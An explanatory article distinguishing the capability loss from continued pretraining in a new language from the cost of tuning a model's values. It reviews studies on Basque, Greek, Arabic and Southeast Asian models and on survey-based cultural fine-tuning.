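# Language training and value tuning: two different costs of adapting a foreign AI model to a country

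## What are the two kinds of training, and how do they come to be counted as one cost?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Building one from scratch takes trillions of words and, usually, thousands of specialised chips. A government that wants a national model may therefore start from one that a foreign company has already trained and released. Singapore has built its publicly funded SEA-LION models this way since the second version.

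Localization means adapting a foreign AI model to a country, and it covers two jobs. One is to teach the model the country's languages, usually by training it further on billions of words of local text. The other is to change the positions the model takes on contested moral, political and religious questions, which developers do with a much smaller set of examples. Both can damage abilities the model already had. A project that tests only its finished model gets one figure for the damage, so readers can easily attribute that damage to localization as a whole, including the change in values.

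Researchers have measured both costs mostly on open models of 3 to 24 billion parameters, which are much smaller than the strongest systems of 2026. Each result therefore applies primarily to the model tested.

### Tokens, weights and base models

Models process text as tokens, which are fragments produced by a program called a tokenizer. A common English word is usually one token, but a word in a language that the tokenizer covers badly is split into several. AI Singapore, the state-backed programme behind SEA-LION, reports in *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) that the tokenizer of its newest starting model cuts Khmer, Lao and Tamil into about five times as many tokens as an earlier SEA-LION tokenizer did. Developers measure the size of a training run in tokens, so a billion tokens of Khmer can contain much less text than a billion tokens of English.

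A model's weights are the numbers it uses to turn the preceding tokens into a probability for every possible next token. A model with 30 billion parameters has 30 billion weights. In training, the program predicts the next token in real text, compares its probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. After trillions of repetitions, the same set of weights stores grammar, arithmetic, facts about Peru and the model's usual answer to questions about capital punishment.

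That sharing is why new training can do harm. In *Cross-Lingual Transfer and Parameter-Efficient Adaptation in the Turkic Language Family*, a theoretical paper on Azerbaijani, Kazakh and related languages, Ibrahimzade and Tabasaransky (2026) point out that an update that helps in one domain may shift the model away from patterns it learned for another. The resulting fall in ability, measured on the same tests before and after training, is called forgetting.

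The base model is the existing, usually foreign, model from which a national version starts. Engineers often use the term more narrowly, for a model that has had no tuning yet. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) describes the standard sequence. Pretraining on a vast body of text yields a "generally capable base model", and developers then tune it to follow instructions and later to reason well or to suit human preferences. The ambiguity matters when someone compares a national model "with its base", because foreign companies often release both an untuned and a tuned version, and the two behave differently.

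### How a foreign model becomes a national one

The usual first step is continued pretraining. The developer trains the base model on a large body of new text, again to predict the next token, in order to improve its fluency and knowledge in languages it handles badly. For its 2025 models, AI Singapore used 200 billion tokens, of which 55% were in Southeast Asian languages, 25% were in English and 20% were program code. According to *SEA-LION* (2025), the team chose those proportions after trial runs of 10 billion tokens each.

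Other runs in the region vary widely in size. *OpenSeal* (2026), a paper on building Southeast Asian models cheaply, lists about 500 billion tokens for a version of SEA-LION v4 that started from Google's Gemma and about 100 billion for one that started from Alibaba's Qwen. For v4.8, AI Singapore used 150 billion tokens on a model of 30 billion parameters and only 33.5 billion on a model of 120 billion. These runs are small next to the original pretraining. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments, puts the pretraining of Meta's Llama 3 at 15.6 trillion tokens, so a 200-billion-token run adds a little over 1%.

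Training runs meant to teach Thai or Burmese also include English and code, largely to limit how much the model forgets. Mixing in text of the kind the model already knew is called replay. AI Singapore included English mathematics, science and code in the v4.8 mixture explicitly to preserve the reasoning of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, the model it started from. Little of the rest of that mixture was raw text. The team gave most weight to instruction data in five regional languages and added pairs of translated sentences. The text in the two stages can thus be more alike than the names suggest, and continued pretraining differs mainly in its volume and purpose.

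The next step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on prompts paired with the answers the developer wants and learns to produce answers of that kind. Developers use it mainly to turn a text predictor into a model that answers questions and follows instructions. Lu and colleagues report that the 70-billion-parameter SEA-LION v3 was trained on 12.3 million instruction pairs in English and 4.5 million in Southeast Asian languages, after continued pretraining on 200 billion tokens. For v4.8, AI Singapore combined fine-tuning with distillation, in which a much larger model (550 billion parameters) scores the smaller model's answers token by token and the smaller model learns to imitate its choices. For the 30-billion-parameter model, the combined stage took 1,200 training steps and 12 hours, compared with 114 hours for continued pretraining, though it used more chips.

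Preference optimization uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked better than the other. Lu and colleagues list 850,000 such pairs for Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. The commonest method, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big), \qquad h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

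where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy of it from before the training began. The quantity $h(y)$ is then simply how much likelier the model has become to give answer $y$ than it was at the start. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and a larger $\beta$ means that a smaller departure from the frozen copy already satisfies the objective.

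This formula depends only on the gap between the two answers. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) note in *Thomson*, a report on a model built by Thomson Reuters, that the loss can therefore improve while both answers become less likely, as long as the likelihood of the rejected one falls faster. They add an ordinary fine-tuning term to keep the preferred answer likely.

The two answers in a pair may differ in accuracy, courtesy or length. If they differ in the position they take on an issue such as divorce or a disputed border, the same procedure becomes value tuning. Value tuning therefore needs no technique beyond the last two steps. A developer can also leave it out. AI Singapore's detailed description of how it tuned v4.8 includes no stage aimed at contested questions.

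Any of these steps can change all the weights or only a few. LoRA, the best-known method for training fewer parameters, freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices, so the model uses $W' = W + BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Ibrahimzade and Tabasaransky expect LoRA to reduce forgetting but not eliminate it, because a large enough change in behaviour must still interfere with something the model has already learned.

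### The argument from one cost to the other

With the steps laid out, it is possible to state the argument that joins the two costs:

1. Heavy localization costs a model general ability.
2. Changing a model's values is part of localization.
3. Therefore the loss of general ability limits how far a country can change its model's values.

The first premise is plausible if "localization" means continued pretraining, in which hundreds of billions of tokens move all the weights. The second is plausible if it means everything a country does to fit a model to itself, including a value-tuning run that may use none of those tokens. The conclusion follows only if the word has the same meaning throughout. The effects of continued pretraining don't necessarily apply to value tuning just because both are called localization.

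The conclusion could still be true if some further fact connected the premises. Perhaps a model's positions depend so heavily on its pretraining text that only billions of tokens of local text can change them, so anyone who wants the values must also do the language training. Value tuning might do comparable damage through a different mechanism. Or the stages may interact, so that long pretraining makes a model more vulnerable to damage from later tuning. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* discusses earlier work in which base models that were pretrained for longer did forget more during fine-tuning. Each of these is an empirical claim that needs its own evidence, which the three-line argument doesn't provide.

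Localization can also be expensive without limiting how far a developer can change a model's values. A loss of ability sets such a limit only if it grows as the values change more and if, at some point, the developer judges it too high and cannot repair it.

### Where the two costs run together

Parts of this argument are easier to find than the whole. Lu and colleagues put continued pretraining, fine-tuning, instruction tuning and safety tuning under one heading, "Tuning based on open-source models", and describe the result as "injecting local knowledge, norms, and constraints". This is reasonable in a guide to procurement, because a minister choosing between buying and building does not need the stages separated. In their criteria for that choice, Lu and colleagues never infer a limit on values from a loss of ability.

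Policy commentary also groups language with values. Fulcrum's *Advancing Southeast Asia's AI Future Through Sovereign AI Models* (2026) adopts a declaration's phrase "languages, cultures, and values" as a single goal. A few paragraphs away, it names the key risk as models not performing well enough to attract users, but it does not connect this risk to the goal. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* (2025) comes closer to a claim about limits. It discusses language adaptation, LoRA and culture together, and warns that fine-tuned models inherit the base model's "embedded cultural biases". That is a different argument from one about lost ability, because the old values could persist even if tuning did not make the model less capable.

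The two kinds of training are therefore merged mostly in how they are measured and named. *SEA-LION-v4.8* illustrates the measurement problem. AI Singapore compared its finished models with NVIDIA's released Nemotron models on SEA-HELM, a test suite in seven Southeast Asian languages. Its 30-billion-parameter model scored 51.57 overall, against 46.89 for Nemotron 3 Nano, but did worse on Malay knowledge questions (53.28 against 61.58) and Indonesian instruction following (80.27 against 88.11). A reader cannot tell whether these differences came from the 150 billion tokens of continued pretraining, the later tuning, or the final step, in which the team merged its weights with those of another Nemotron model. That merge may have restored some abilities and disturbed others. To its credit, AI Singapore presents continued pretraining and tuning as separate tracks and has released the model from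 the end of each stage, so anyone with the hardware could test the stages separately.

Broad labels also make the two kinds of training hard to tell apart. In *Fluent but Foreign*, Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2025) compared six Indian models with six global ones and found the Indian models no closer to Indian norms. They call the process behind the Indian models "regional fine-tuning" and describe the group as "trained or finetuned on Indian language corpora", which could cover very different training methods. One of the six is Sarvam-M, a 24-billion-parameter model from May 2025. Sarvam AI's blog post *Sarvam-M* describes applying supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning (training by rewards, here for answers that a program can check) to an open pretrained model, which is very different from training on 200 billion tokens of new text.

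When Agarwal and colleagues compared each Indian model with its base, they used the instruction-tuned variant of every model. However, NVIDIA's catalogue page, *sarvamai / sarvam-m*, lists the starting point of Sarvam-M as Mistral-Small-3.1-24B-Base-2503, the untuned release. Part of any difference between Sarvam-M and the Mistral model may therefore come from Mistral's own tuning, which Sarvam-M never had. Sarvam AI's model card, *sarvam-m*, also compares the finished model with "the base model" once and reports only improvements, averaging 20% on Indian-language benchmarks and 21.6% on mathematics.

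Agarwal and colleagues conclude from comparisons of this kind that "regional training displaces general knowledge without reliably adding localized knowledge". This is a fair summary of their scores, but it attributes both a loss of ability and a failure of cultural adaptation to "regional training", which differed from model to model. A hurried reader could easily take the loss as the explanation of the failure. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) reports results for "cultural fine-tuning", which sounds like the same treatment but is aimed directly at matching the answers of particular cultural groups. The match improved on every model, by between 1.7 points (Gemma-2) and 11.9 points (Mistral).

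The term "catastrophic forgetting" is used even more broadly. Researchers first described it in small neural networks in the late 1980s. Ibrahimzade and Tabasaransky apply it to adapting a model "to new tasks or languages". *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* uses it for what supervised fine-tuning does to a pretrained model. Chen and colleagues use it when comparing supervised fine-tuning with DPO, though they note that in large models the loss is rarely catastrophic and looks more like slow erosion. All these uses are correct, but the term describes a symptom, so two teams that report it may have done very different things to their models. The narrower term "alignment tax" specifies one cause, and means the part of a model's general ability lost through training it to follow human preferences.

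These individual cases do not show how often anyone draws the wrong conclusion from them, but they do show that the usual figures and terms would not prevent that mistake.

The two costs can be counted separately, as Chen and colleagues demonstrate. Theirs was a corporate project, although they too speak of sovereignty. They started from two Qwen models, of 397 and 35 billion parameters, which Alibaba had already tuned. They changed the models' values first, by editing some weights directly and then running DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer reflected a public written constitution. On a benchmark of geopolitically contested topics scored from 0 to 100, both models gained roughly 75 points, while their average over 18 tests of general competence stayed within one point of its starting value.

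Continued pretraining on 200 billion tokens came only after that, and it did reduce the models' general ability. Abilities gained from earlier tuning declined the most. LoRA, lower learning rates and shorter runs each protected general ability, but reduced the new knowledge gained by about as much. Averaging the weights from before and after the run recovered most of the loss.

The new text was largely law, news and regulation, so the parallel with learning a language is loose. Value tuning also lowered safety and robustness scores. In the report's table for the larger model, the adversarial safety score fell from 95.9 for the original Qwen to 78.8 for the value-tuned version, and the robustness score fell from 66.7 to 42.2. On the smaller model, both scores fell by about a point and a half.

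## What does a model lose when it is trained heavily on a new language?

Researchers noticed the cost of language training soon after large multilingual models became freely available. BLOOM covered 46 languages but left out others, including Russian, Korean and Greek. In *BLOOM+1*, Yong, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2022) tried to add eight languages to versions of the model with 560 million to 7.1 billion weights. One of their methods was to continue pretraining on about 200 million tokens of only the new language. At every model size, this lowered scores on an English test of whether one sentence follows from another. They reported the result in an appendix and left the remedy to later work. For models above 3 billion weights, they recommended freezing the original weights and training small added layers, known as adapters, which also gave better results in the new languages.

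Adapters could do harm too. BLOOMZ is a version of BLOOM tuned on many kinds of task so that it could follow written instructions. The smallest BLOOMZ scored about 38.5% on German inference questions, where guessing gives 33%. After Yong and colleagues fitted it with adapters trained on ordinary German text, it scored no better than guessing. It lost the skill that the task tuning had added, though it had little of that skill to begin with. Chen and colleagues later saw the same kind of loss with legal text.

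### Basque with and without English

These early tests compared a model before and after training. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) also tracked the model step by step during training. Their study, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, appeared in July 2025 in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics' annual meeting.

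Most of their runs start from Llama 2 7B, a Meta model with 7 billion weights. They picked it because its original training text was overwhelmingly English. Basque and Arabic made up less than 0.005% of that text, and Indonesian 0.03%. They trained all the weights for 10,000 steps on a corpus of 4.7 billion Basque tokens. One run used only Basque, and the other drew 20% of its tokens from English documents.

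Elhady and colleagues studied whether including English in the training mixture, besides protecting a model's English, also affects its ability in Basque. They report no scores on English tests. They measured the loss of a more general skill and how that loss affected the model's Basque.

Their first measure was perplexity, which expresses how well a model predicts text it has not seen. For a passage of $N$ tokens,

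$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The expression in brackets is the average training loss, so perplexity is the training objective in a different unit. A model that always narrows the next token down to four equally likely candidates, one of them correct, has a perplexity of 4. Lower is better.

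Llama 2 7B started with a perplexity of 23.64 on held-out Basque text, so it typically gave the right token a probability of about 4%. The Basque-only run lowered perplexity to 3.58 (a probability of about 28%), and the mixed run lowered it to 3.35 (about 30%). Each recipe had the lower perplexity in three of the study's six pairs of runs, so including English made almost no difference to how well the models did on the training objective.

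The model from the mixed run did better on exams than the Basque-only model. On four sets of multiple-choice questions written in Basque, where guessing would score about 26%, Llama 2 7B scored 27.43% before the extra training. The mixed run raised this to 34.14%, while the Basque-only run raised it to only 28.89% after 4.7 billion tokens of Basque. On a translated mathematics test, the score rose from 2.4% to 9.6% after the mixed run and fell to 1.9% after the Basque-only run.

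A low score on such an exam could mean that the model doesn't know Basque well enough, or that it has become worse at in-context learning, which is working out a task from a few examples in the prompt, without further training. Exam prompts depend on this skill because their sample questions show the model what form the answer should take.

To separate the two, Elhady and colleagues built a test called Copain, short for contextual pattern inference, which involves almost no language. One prompt gives three completed lines, "85, 24, 63: 85", "29, 47, 79: 79" and "59, 77, 41: 77", followed by "19, 81, 88:" for the model to complete. Each completed line ends with its largest number, so the correct answer is 88. In other tasks, the answer is the smallest or middle number, the only even or odd number, or the letter that comes first or last in the alphabet. Copain has seven tasks with 150 items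 each, and only an exact match counts as correct.

Llama 2 7B scored 44.67% on Copain before any Basque training, 43.43% after the mixed run, and 20.12% after the Basque-only run. Copying a random entry from each list would score about 31%, so the Basque-only model did worse than guessing. This suggests that it often returned something that wasn't in the list.

### The first thousand steps

Most of that damage came at the beginning. In the Basque-only run, Copain accuracy fell almost to zero within the first few of the 10,000 steps, then climbed slowly and ended at less than half its starting value. In the mixed run, accuracy slipped a little over the first 2,000 steps and then stayed nearly level.

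A developer watching the usual measures would have missed this. The two runs have almost identical Basque perplexity curves. Their exam accuracy diverged only from about step 3,000, when the mixed run suddenly gained 8 points and the Basque-only run never did. Perplexity computed on the answers to the exam questions shows the damage earlier. In the first steps of the Basque-only run, the model assigned much lower probability to both right and wrong answers, and the gap between them, which a model needs to choose well, stayed small. In the mixed run, only the wrong answers became less probable.

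Elhady and colleagues also measured parameter shift, the distance between a model's current weights and its starting weights. They calculated it for each layer as the square root of the summed squared changes, then averaged it over the layers. The Basque-only model was 7 times as far from its starting point as the mixed model at step 100, and 15 times as far at step 1,000. The Basque-only model moved further in its first 10 steps than the mixed model did in the whole run.

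The researchers infer that an abrupt switch of language causes large changes to the weights early in training, and that these changes destroy in-context learning before the model has learned enough Basque to use it in that language. Including English in the training data makes the switch less abrupt. This explanation is plausible because a model's abilities share the same weights, but the timing alone can't prove it.

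Two further experiments are better evidence. In one, the training data included English for only the first 1,000 steps and was entirely Basque after that. The model finished with 42.94% on Copain and 35.12% on the Basque exams, about the same as when English was included throughout, so the English evidently had its effect early in training.

The other experiment used no English at all. After every training step, they set the weights to a blend of their new values and those of one step before:

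$$\theta_t = 0.92\,\theta_{t-1} + 0.08\,\theta'_t$$

Here $\theta'_t$ is the weights that the ordinary training step would have produced. This model scored 42.66% on Copain and 34.89% on the exams. Since it was given no English, the most natural explanation is that restraining the weights was enough.

One detail in the appendix is hard to reconcile with this. Taken literally, the formula shrinks every step to 8% of its size, much as a learning rate about twelve times lower would. But when Elhady and colleagues cut the learning rate tenfold in preliminary Basque-only runs, Copain still fell to 29.43%, perplexity got no lower than 8.29, and the exam score did not improve. Some ways of limiting the updates evidently help and others don't, and the formula alone does not explain which.

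### Why LoRA kept the ability but gained little

LoRA also restrains the weights, because its low-rank correction can change them only along a limited number of directions. Elhady and colleagues used a rank of 512, which adds about 20% to the number of weights, and trained on Basque alone. The weights moved even less than in the mixed run. Copain accuracy stayed at 39.61%, almost double the figure for full Basque-only training, but the exam score was 28.03%, barely above the untouched model's 27.43%.

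In their account, in-context learning survived because the weights had moved so little, but the same constraint left too little room to learn the language. The perplexity figure complicates the second claim. With LoRA, perplexity fell to 3.68, close to the 3.58 of full training, so the model had become about as good at predicting Basque text. It still failed to turn that ability into correct answers.

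LoRA may also do better than this one run suggests. Earlier work cited by Elhady and colleagues found that LoRA with well-chosen settings outperformed full training for languages with little text when the mixture contained no English. Yong and colleagues found something similar with their adapters. Continued pretraining gave lower perplexity on Russian than the adapters did, but in the larger models it gave worse results on the tasks. Both studies therefore show that perplexity on local text, which developers can measure during training, is a poor guide to what the finished model can do.

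### Results that don't fit the pattern

The Llama 2 result in Basque was among the most extreme of six. Elhady and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other starting models in Basque, and with Llama 2 7B in Arabic and Indonesian on samples of about the same size. The table gives all scores in per cent.

| Starting model and language | Copain before | Copain after, with English | Copain after, no English | Local exams before | Local exams after, with English | Local exams after, no English |
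|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Basque | 44.67 | 43.43 | 20.12 | 27.43 | 34.14 | 28.89 |
| Llama 2 13B, Basque | 49.23 | 47.80 | 29.43 | 29.52 | 42.52 | 35.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Basque | 41.32 | 42.04 | 41.19 | 42.31 | 55.75 | 54.84 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Basque | 51.90 | 50.23 | 43.59 | 42.22 | 49.39 | 45.95 |
| Llama 2 7B, Arabic | 44.67 | 32.60 | 23.80 | 32.45 | 34.34 | 32.67 |
| Llama 2 7B, Indonesian | 44.67 | 30.79 | 27.34 | 26.65 | 30.79 | 26.92 |

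Llama 3.1 8B lost practically nothing. Its three Copain scores differ by only a point or so, which is noise on 1,050 items. The model also gained more than 12 points on the Basque exams with no English in the training mixture. Elhady and colleagues attribute this to its head start. Its Basque perplexity was already 2.18, against 23.64 for Llama 2 7B, so training on Basque was less disruptive.

That explanation is reasonable but incomplete. Gemma 2 9B started from almost the same perplexity, 2.28, and still lost 8 points on Copain without English. (Perplexities are only roughly comparable between models that have different tokenizers, which weakens the comparison in both directions.)

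The Arabic and Indonesian runs are harder to explain. A fifth of the tokens was English in both, as in Basque, but Copain fell by 12 and 14 points, to about the level of random copying. Llama 2 7B also had a lower starting perplexity in these languages (4.36 for Arabic and 6.27 for Indonesian) than in Basque, so if only distance from the new language mattered, these runs should have lost less. In Arabic, limiting the English to the first 1,000 steps protected the model better than including it throughout (39.66% against 32.60%), and blending the weights without any English did better still, at 42.76%. In Indonesian neither measure helped much. Elhady and colleagues concede that adding English does not always work, and that the right amount of restraint depends on settings they had to find by trial.

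For a country choosing a base model in 2026, the Llama 3.1 row is probably more relevant, since developers now rarely start from a model as focused on English as Llama 2. But a model that already knows more of the new language may gain less from further training. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) compared nine models adapted to Québec French on a test of that dialect. Continued pretraining added 8.2 points to the score of CroissantLLM, a model with 1.35 billion weights, and between 0.1 and 1.5 points to the scores of most of the others. Two of the most capable models got worse, Llama 3.1 8B by 1.4 points and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B by 2.2.

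The effect of switching languages is clearest by comparison with continued pretraining that involves no switch. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) reports on six small models that were pretrained further on newer text in the same language to update their factual knowledge. Each model's average score on 13 general tests stayed within one percentage point of its base model's. Only CommonsenseQA showed a clear loss, which was largest in the models that had learned the most new facts.

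### Replay in practice

Including English text when training a model on Basque is a form of replay, which means mixing in text like the data the model first learned from. A fairly small amount of replay often helps a lot. *EvoLM* (2025) took a model with 1 billion weights, pretrained on 160 billion tokens, and trained it further on up to 50 billion tokens of specialised text. The model's accuracy on general tests fell as this further training got longer. Mixing in 8 billion tokens, or 5%, of the original pretraining data kept accuracy higher at every length.

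In the Québec French study, where the model risked losing standard French, the returns from replay diminished quickly. Without replay, CroissantLLM ended with a perplexity of 9.62 on standard French text. This improved to 8.67 when standard French made up 10% of the mixture, but only to 8.47 at 50%. Perplexity on Québec French rose slightly, from 15.99 without replay to 16.02 at 10% and 16.22 at 50%. Scores on individual tests changed much more, and in both directions. Replay at 50% raised the score on a set of yes-or-no questions from 40.8 to 50.1 and lowered the score on film reviews from 50.8 to 43.1.

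Replay in the strict sense needs the original pretraining data, which a country that downloads a foreign model rarely has. *Replay on Demand* (2026) adapts models to German with a mixture of about 35% new text and 65% replay. For NVIDIA's Nemotron, it replays the model's original data. Alibaba has not published the data behind Qwen3.5, so for that model the paper uses NVIDIA's corpus instead. It warns that a worse fit to substitute text is a less reliable sign of lost ability than a worse fit to the original data.

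National projects work under the same limitation and mix in English text that they choose themselves. *Krikri* (Roussis, Voukoutis and colleagues, 2025) describes a Greek model that the Athena Research Center built from Llama 3.1 8B with 110 billion tokens, about 23% of them English. The developers started with a larger share of English and reduced it during training, a schedule much like the one that worked in Basque. They also returned at intervals to short stretches of English or code.

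Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) were even more cautious in *Fanar 2.0*, where they built Qatar's sovereign model from Google's Gemma 3 27B. They did three separate training runs of 50, 70 and 30 billion tokens, with 45 to 50% of the text in English and a peak learning rate a hundred times lower than in the Basque experiments. They then averaged the weights of the three resulting models, with the first counting for 60% and the others for 20% each.

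English held up on average in both projects. For Fanar, the average over a set of English tests was 79.99% for the original Gemma and 80.10% for the merged model, while the Arabic average rose from 63.32% to 66.62%. Each of the three runs lost between a third and six-tenths of a point of English in its closing phase, when the learning rate falls to zero, but merging them made up for the loss. For Krikri, Roussis and colleagues report that the English average rose from 66.2% to 67.0%, although the six scores they list average 66.8%. Four of the six scores fell, by 0.7 to 2.0 points. The score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 66.2% to 65.1%. The average rose only because the score on one reading test, Belebele, rose from 71.5% to 79.8%, while the average of the other five fell from 65.1% to 64.2%. Qatar's previous model, described in *Fanar* (2025), beat Gemma 2, its starting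 point, on all but two English tests.

Krikri lost about a point in English but gained about ten in Greek. *GreekMMLU* (2026), a test that other researchers compiled from native Greek material, reports 53.10% for Llama 3.1 8B and 63.33% for the Greek version before any instruction tuning. The English loss is far smaller than the collapse in the Basque-only run, which deliberately left out the precautions these teams took. The teams don't report a version trained without those precautions, so we can't tell how much of the result is due to replay and how much to a better starting model.

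Averages can also hide losses in harder skills. The chat version of Krikri scored 25.70% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, while Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 31.09%. Krikri also scored lower in mathematics (11.78% against 15.56%) but much higher at following precise instructions (60.79% against 49.22%). Roussis and colleagues built their chat model from the untuned Llama and did their own instruction tuning, so it never had Meta's. The 5-point gap on MMLU-Pro may therefore come from training on 110 billion tokens of mostly Greek text or from differences between the two teams' tuning, and the published scores aren't enough to determine which.

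## What does a model lose when its values are changed with a small dataset?

A dataset for changing a model's values may hold only a few hundred examples, while language training uses billions of tokens. Many of these datasets are based on the World Values Survey, an international poll in which people in dozens of countries answer the same questions. For one item, respondents say whether they agree that "men make better political leaders than women do". Because the questions are the same everywhere, a developer can turn the results into training examples where the right answer to a question depends on the country.

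The loss of ability from such tuning is easy to mismeasure. A model can fail a knowledge test because it no longer knows the answers, or because it no longer gives them in the form the test requires. Tuning on general preference data, which developers collect to make a model helpful, raises the same problem on a larger scale.

### Fifty survey questions

In *CultureLLM*, Li, Sitaram and colleagues (2024) developed a method that later researchers adopted. They chose 50 survey questions on seven topics, including religion, migration and political participation. GPT-4 rephrased each question, and the researchers filtered out versions whose meaning had changed, keeping five per question. They then made two variants of each rephrasing by swapping in synonyms, which gave 500 new examples. Each example kept the survey respondents' answer to the original question.

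They used this data to tune GPT-3.5 for nine cultures through OpenAI's paid tuning service, at about $6 a model. They tested the models in nine languages on offensive language, hate speech, bias and similar judgements. The tuned models beat plain GPT-3.5 by 8.1% on average.

Li and colleagues also tested for forgetting, using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language tasks. To save money, they used 100 questions from each of 21 BIG-Bench Hard tasks. They conclude that the tuning "does not decrease performance in most benchmarks", and they saw some improvement on BIG-Bench Hard. They suggest that cultural data and general reasoning may have some hidden connection.

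A simpler possibility is that the tuned models had learned to answer directly, which could raise their scores on any automatically graded test without improving their reasoning. Li and colleagues observed that GPT-3.5 often answered cultural questions with long, neutral replies, while the tuned models gave a clear opinion. They didn't check this explanation, and outsiders couldn't examine what the tuning had changed because OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3.5 private. The test is now mainly of historical interest because the model is several generations old.

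### Ten cultures and a knowledge test

Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, applied the recipe to open models and examined more directly what the models lose. They defined ten cultures by language and region: Arabic (Iraq and Jordan), Bengali, Chinese, English (the United States), German, Greek, Korean, Portuguese (Brazil), Spanish (Argentina and Mexico) and Turkish. For each, they trained a separate rank-64 LoRA adapter with six passes through that culture's data.

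They compared three kinds of training data:

- Survey answers, multiplied by Li and colleagues' method.
- A Wikipedia article on the culture, between about 3,700 and 15,600 tokens long.
- NormAd, a collection of etiquette rules with short stories that illustrate them. In a British one, a woman texts a friend before visiting and asks whether she should leave by a certain time, and the question is whether she behaved acceptably.

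The etiquette sets were small and uneven. The Korean adapter learned from 27 samples and the Arabic one from 239, or about 103,000 tokens.

Adilazuarda and colleagues measured general ability with MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. They measured cultural adaptation with 59 datasets containing 68,607 texts, mostly social media posts and comments that people in each culture had labelled as offensive, hateful or harmless. They scored both tests with F1. For each possible answer, F1 combines how often the model is right when it gives that answer with how often it gives that answer when it should. A perfect score is 100.

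The table gives the MMLU scores of the instruction-tuned versions of three models, averaged over the adapters, along with C-DIST, a measure of cultural distinctiveness with a maximum of 1.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | Llama 3.1 8B, C-DIST | Gemma 2 9B, MMLU | Gemma 2 9B, C-DIST | Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | Qwen2.5 7B, C-DIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 42.78 | 0.76 | 45.31 | 0.81 | 68.32 | 0.92 |
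| Wikipedia | 26.33 | 0.81 | 8.23 | 0.83 | 58.32 | 0.89 |
| Etiquette | 19.63 | 0.85 | 8.07 | 0.79 | 65.57 | 0.91 |
| Survey and Wikipedia | 49.02 | 0.78 | 47.05 | 0.80 | 68.22 | 0.90 |
| Survey and etiquette | 50.43 | 0.89 | 55.19 | 0.83 | 67.51 | 0.94 |
| All three | 52.61 | 0.76 | 64.94 | 0.73 | 67.33 | 0.86 |

Llama scored 45.38 on MMLU before any tuning. Tuning on survey answers lowered its score by 2.6 points, although Adilazuarda and colleagues describe this result in their text as an improvement. Tuning on etiquette stories alone lowered the original score by almost 26 points, while tuning on both raised it by 5 points. The paper gives no MMLU score for Gemma or Qwen before tuning, so readers can only compare the tuned versions of each model with one another.

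Qwen's scores hardly changed. Five of the six lie between 65.57 and 68.32, and only the Wikipedia adapters did clearly worse. The same etiquette data that nearly wiped out Gemma's score left Qwen within 3 points of its survey-tuned result, so the loss depends heavily on which model a country starts from.

### Is the small fall real?

The 2.6-point fall after survey tuning is an average over ten adapters, which scored from 40.11 (Portuguese) to 46.05 (Greek). The Greek and Bengali adapters did slightly better than the untuned model. Adilazuarda and colleagues trained with a single random seed, so we can't tell how much the scores would vary between runs.

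The untuned version of Llama 3.1 8B shows how unstable these figures are. Its average score fell only from 35.05 to 33.57, but the Bengali adapter scored 48.67 and the Turkish one 19.74. All ten adapters learned from the same questions, with different answers. It seems unlikely that Bangladeshi opinions about family and religion could raise a score in biology and mathematics by 14 points, or that Turkish opinions could lower it by 15.

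Adilazuarda and colleagues also scored MMLU a second way, by looking at the probabilities that the model gave to the possible answers instead of the text it wrote. For the untuned Llama, the Bengali adapter now came last, with 22.53, and the scores of all ten fell within 10 points of each other. If an adapter can be first on one method and last on the other, the scores must depend on more than knowledge. (The second method can't settle the matter for the instruction-tuned Llama. Nine of its ten figures there are identical to those from the first method, so they may not be a separate measurement.)

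The scores were also low before tuning. Roussis and colleagues, who built the Greek model Krikri, measured 66.2% on MMLU for the same untuned Llama 3.1 8B that scored 35.05 here. The two teams used different metrics and prompts, which probably explains much of the gap. But a test setup that captures so little of what a model knows is poor at detecting a loss of 2 or 3 points.

Adilazuarda and colleagues call these changes "factual knowledge interference". Their claim that scores fluctuate after survey tuning is better supported. For the small changes, their data don't establish that the model lost any facts.

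### Why the large falls look like a lost habit of answering

Adilazuarda and colleagues instead attribute the collapse after etiquette training to a reduced ability to follow instructions. As evidence, they counted how often each model gave an answer that their script could not read. After etiquette training alone, this happened on 72.3% of MMLU questions for Llama, 82.7% for Gemma and 10.1% for Qwen. The instruction-tuned models had no unreadable answers on MMLU before tuning, and none after survey tuning or any of the mixtures.

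This matters so much because the scoring script lets the model write up to 25 tokens, then looks for an answer marker followed by a letter from A to D. If it finds none, it records the answer as "A". A model that knows the capital of Peru but starts a story about table manners therefore gets the same mark as a model that guesses "A".

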